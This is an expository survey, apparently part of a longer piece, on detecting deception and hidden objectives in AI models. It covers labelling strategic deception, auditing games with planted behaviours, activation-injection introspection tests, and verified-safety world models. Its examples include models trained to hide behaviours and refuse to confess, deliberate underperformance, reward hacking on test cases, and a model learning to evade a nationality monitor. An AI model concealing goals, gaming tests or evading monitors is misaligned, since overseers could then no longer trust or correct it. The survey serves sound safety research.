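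Evaluators could also keep checking the model during real use, but this helps only if they can detect the first failure and it does limited damage. Santos-Grueiro recommends recording activations as well as answers. This could reveal an internal difference between two models, but evaluators would still need examples of what deception looks like inside a model to work out which one is dangerous.

### Why deception is hard to label

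When a model claims that Java's `abs` never returns a negative number, running the function shows that the claim is false, but not whether the model was mistaken or lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples needed to test a detector for *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example, researchers must know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

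Many behaviours that look deceptive have simpler explanations. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The summarising model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor or only acquired a habit that training rewarded.

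A model may also say something false because it is playing a role. In an honesty test, researchers told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a guard at a secret facility and had an incident to hide from the president. It assured the president that every document was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. This answer would count as dishonest under the test, although the model may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. When asked who would write prompts like those in the test, the model often guessed an AI safety researcher.

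In another case, a user asked Gemma, a smaller Google model, a question about viruses and said a correct answer would help build a biological weapon. Gemma chose a wrong option, then said it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. An attempt to deceive the user would probably not have included this explanation. A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they had difficulty getting it to say otherwise, so its false statements about its identity may have been sincere.

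Researchers could label a response as deceptive only when the model states an intention to deceive in its chain of thought. Those labels are fairly safe, but a detector tested on them would pass if it only recognised such statements. The method would also label deception as honest whenever the model didn't write down its intention. Looking for statements the model knows to be false, instead of deception, avoids questions about the model's goals, but researchers still need to know what it believes.

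The dependence argument, that a readout is only as trustworthy as the known answers used to validate it, is therefore especially damaging for deception detectors. However, those answers need not be quick to obtain. Investigators could spend weeks on one suspicious case, changing what the model has been told about its listener to see whether its behaviour changes as it would if the model were reasoning about the listener's beliefs. A few dozen such cases could then test a detector that runs in a fraction of a second. Smith and colleagues favour such experiments, but in 2025 they thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings, which would leave no natural cases to study.

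### Planting a secret and looking for it

Another way to get known answers is to train a model to have a hidden objective or behavior and ask other people to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, which was connected with reward hacking, in an *auditing game* that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025. In another game that year, players could not identify deliberately underperforming models from their inputs and outputs alone. Human players can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent that could play thousands of times.

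The researchers started from a model with 70 billion weights and trained each copy to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some copies on sample conversations and others on documents that described the behaviour. Many copies revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method. There was one model for each combination of behaviour, type of training material and method of discouraging disclosure, which gave 56 in total.

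The investigating agent could chat with the model in every run, and in most runs it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if another language model judged that at least one guess described the planted behaviour.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Continuing ordinary text outside the chat format | 58.0 |
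| Writing the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Starting the answer with words chosen by the investigator | 51.6 |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3 |

The three most successful tools used no internal information. In each, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat alone.

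Tools that used activations helped with only some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessions, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. In one case, sparse autoencoders revealed features related to AI regulation, and the agent found a model's bias against such regulation in eight of 16 runs, up from one. It found the bias in 15 of 16 runs with two of the tools that used no internal information.

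Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, and no internal tool helped the agent discover this. When the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

These results count against the view that only internal evidence can reveal what a model hides, but they don't show that the internal tools produced no clues. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers to test cases. The autoencoders identified a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable investigator might make better use of such clues.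 The experiment also did not measure an important kind of error, accusing a harmless model, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent always made ten guesses. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have.

Planted secrets may not resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's representations, whereas a fault that emerged gradually might be spread more widely. Training a model to produce certain outputs may also make it produce them automatically, without any intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues add that planted beliefs can be hard to confirm, because the usual test is whether the model expresses the belief, and a model that has also learned to conceal it will fail that test.

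A tool that fails on planted cases might still work on natural ones, because thorough training against confessions could make a planted secret harder to find than a natural one. Average success across the tools ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent on the hardest, and nobody knows which group a naturally deceptive model would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted case, which at least prevents false confidence based on success with one kind.

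### Asking a model about its own activations

Researchers can plant a specific internal state in a model, which is more precise than planting a behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed a model's activations directly and asked the model whether it noticed. Because the experimenter chose the internal state, the model's report can be checked against it.

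Lindsey obtained a pattern for a concept such as "ocean" by recording the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about ocean" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected one. He counted a trial as a success only if the model coherently said yes, identified the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept in any other way. Without the last condition, the model could have inferred the injection from its own words.

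Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials with the best choice of layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercially released models claimed to detect one. Many failures were simple denials, including one in which the injected pattern still influenced the wording: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

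An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answered no, and found no increase in yes answers. But *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites work in which injections made models more likely to say yes, so other models need the same control.

Later experiments with publicly available models partly confirmed the results. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights could detect injections. It also cites an experiment in which suppressing a model's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Training can therefore hide some of this ability. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which used 821 concepts, Qwen and Llama models often detected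 that something had been injected but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple".

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether the models detect injections. In the original experiment, every trial with an injection was unusual, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was odd. The researchers added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. A Llama and a Qwen model that had passed the original test often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama did little better than guessing and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original test doesn't establish introspection, though they don't claim that models lack it.

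Self-reports may not reveal deception. A model that can detect its unusual states may have nothing to report if it routinely deceives its users. A deceptive model could also give a false report, since a report is itself an output. Special training can make models much more reliable at detecting injections, but it doesn't make their other reports honest.

Error rates are another obstacle. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. If the state a developer is looking for occurs in one conversation in 1,000, and the model reports it 20 per cent of the time when it occurs, 100,000 conversations would produce 20 correct reports. A false-alarm rate of 3 per cent would add about 3,000 wrong ones. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and notes that injection puts a model in an unnatural situation, so even these rates may not apply to states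 that arise by themselves.

### Proving what a system can do

A different response is to stop asking what a model believes or intends and prove that its actions can't cause certain harms. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a family of such approaches. A guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components:

- a *world model*, which describes how the system and its environment affect each other
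- a *safety specification*, which states the property the system must have
- a *verifier*, which establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the diamond, the world model would describe the building, the camera and what a thief could do. The specification might be that the chance of losing the diamond in a year is below one in a million. The AI system would propose a plan and a proof that the plan meets this limit, and the verifier would check the proof. The owner wouldn't need to know whether the AI system was honest, because a sound verifier would reject any bad plan it proposed.

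The proof relies on a world model that has not itself been proved. If the model assumes that the diamond is present whenever the camera shows it, a plan to tamper with the camera could pass. The verification would still be correct, just as a proof about a compression program can be correct without covering damaged files. The guarantee also can't be stronger than people's confidence in the world model. If there is a one in a hundred chance that the model leaves out something important, the owner can't put the total risk below about one in a hundred, even if the proof puts the risk within the model at one in a million.

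*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates part of this objection. It requires a world model with enough detail for the specification and the intended use, not a complete model of the world. Where possible, the model should also be cautious, allowing for more possibilities than can really occur. For example, if engineers think a mechanical arm exerts between 40 and 60 newtons, they could require the proof to hold for anything from 0 to 100. When people are unsure which world model is right, the guarantee can cover several at once.

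This deals well with uncertainty that the engineers know about, but it doesn't help with a way of tampering that none of the models includes. If the models allow for too many possibilities, no useful plan will pass. However, people can read an explicit world model, criticise it and compare it with measurements before they rely on it, which they can't do with a language model's internal picture of the world unless an internal readout recovers it. So the proposal still requires trust, but it moves much of that trust to something outsiders can examine.

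That advantage shrinks if the world model is a large neural network. Engineers may be able to describe a vault by hand, but they could hardly do the same for a city or a conversation. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models in a form that software can analyse. The proofs would use a simplified version of the model, with a measure of how far it departs from the detailed one. The paper presents this as a vision for the next generation of agents and cites early results for some of the parts.

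*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, emphasises that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish that a learned world model is safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or execution, and can persist when the model is updated. Searching for plans makes this worse, since the search may favour plans whose results the model wrongly predicts to be good. To check a claim about what a plan will do, people would therefore need to test the model on the unusual plans that the search selects, as well as on ordinary ones.
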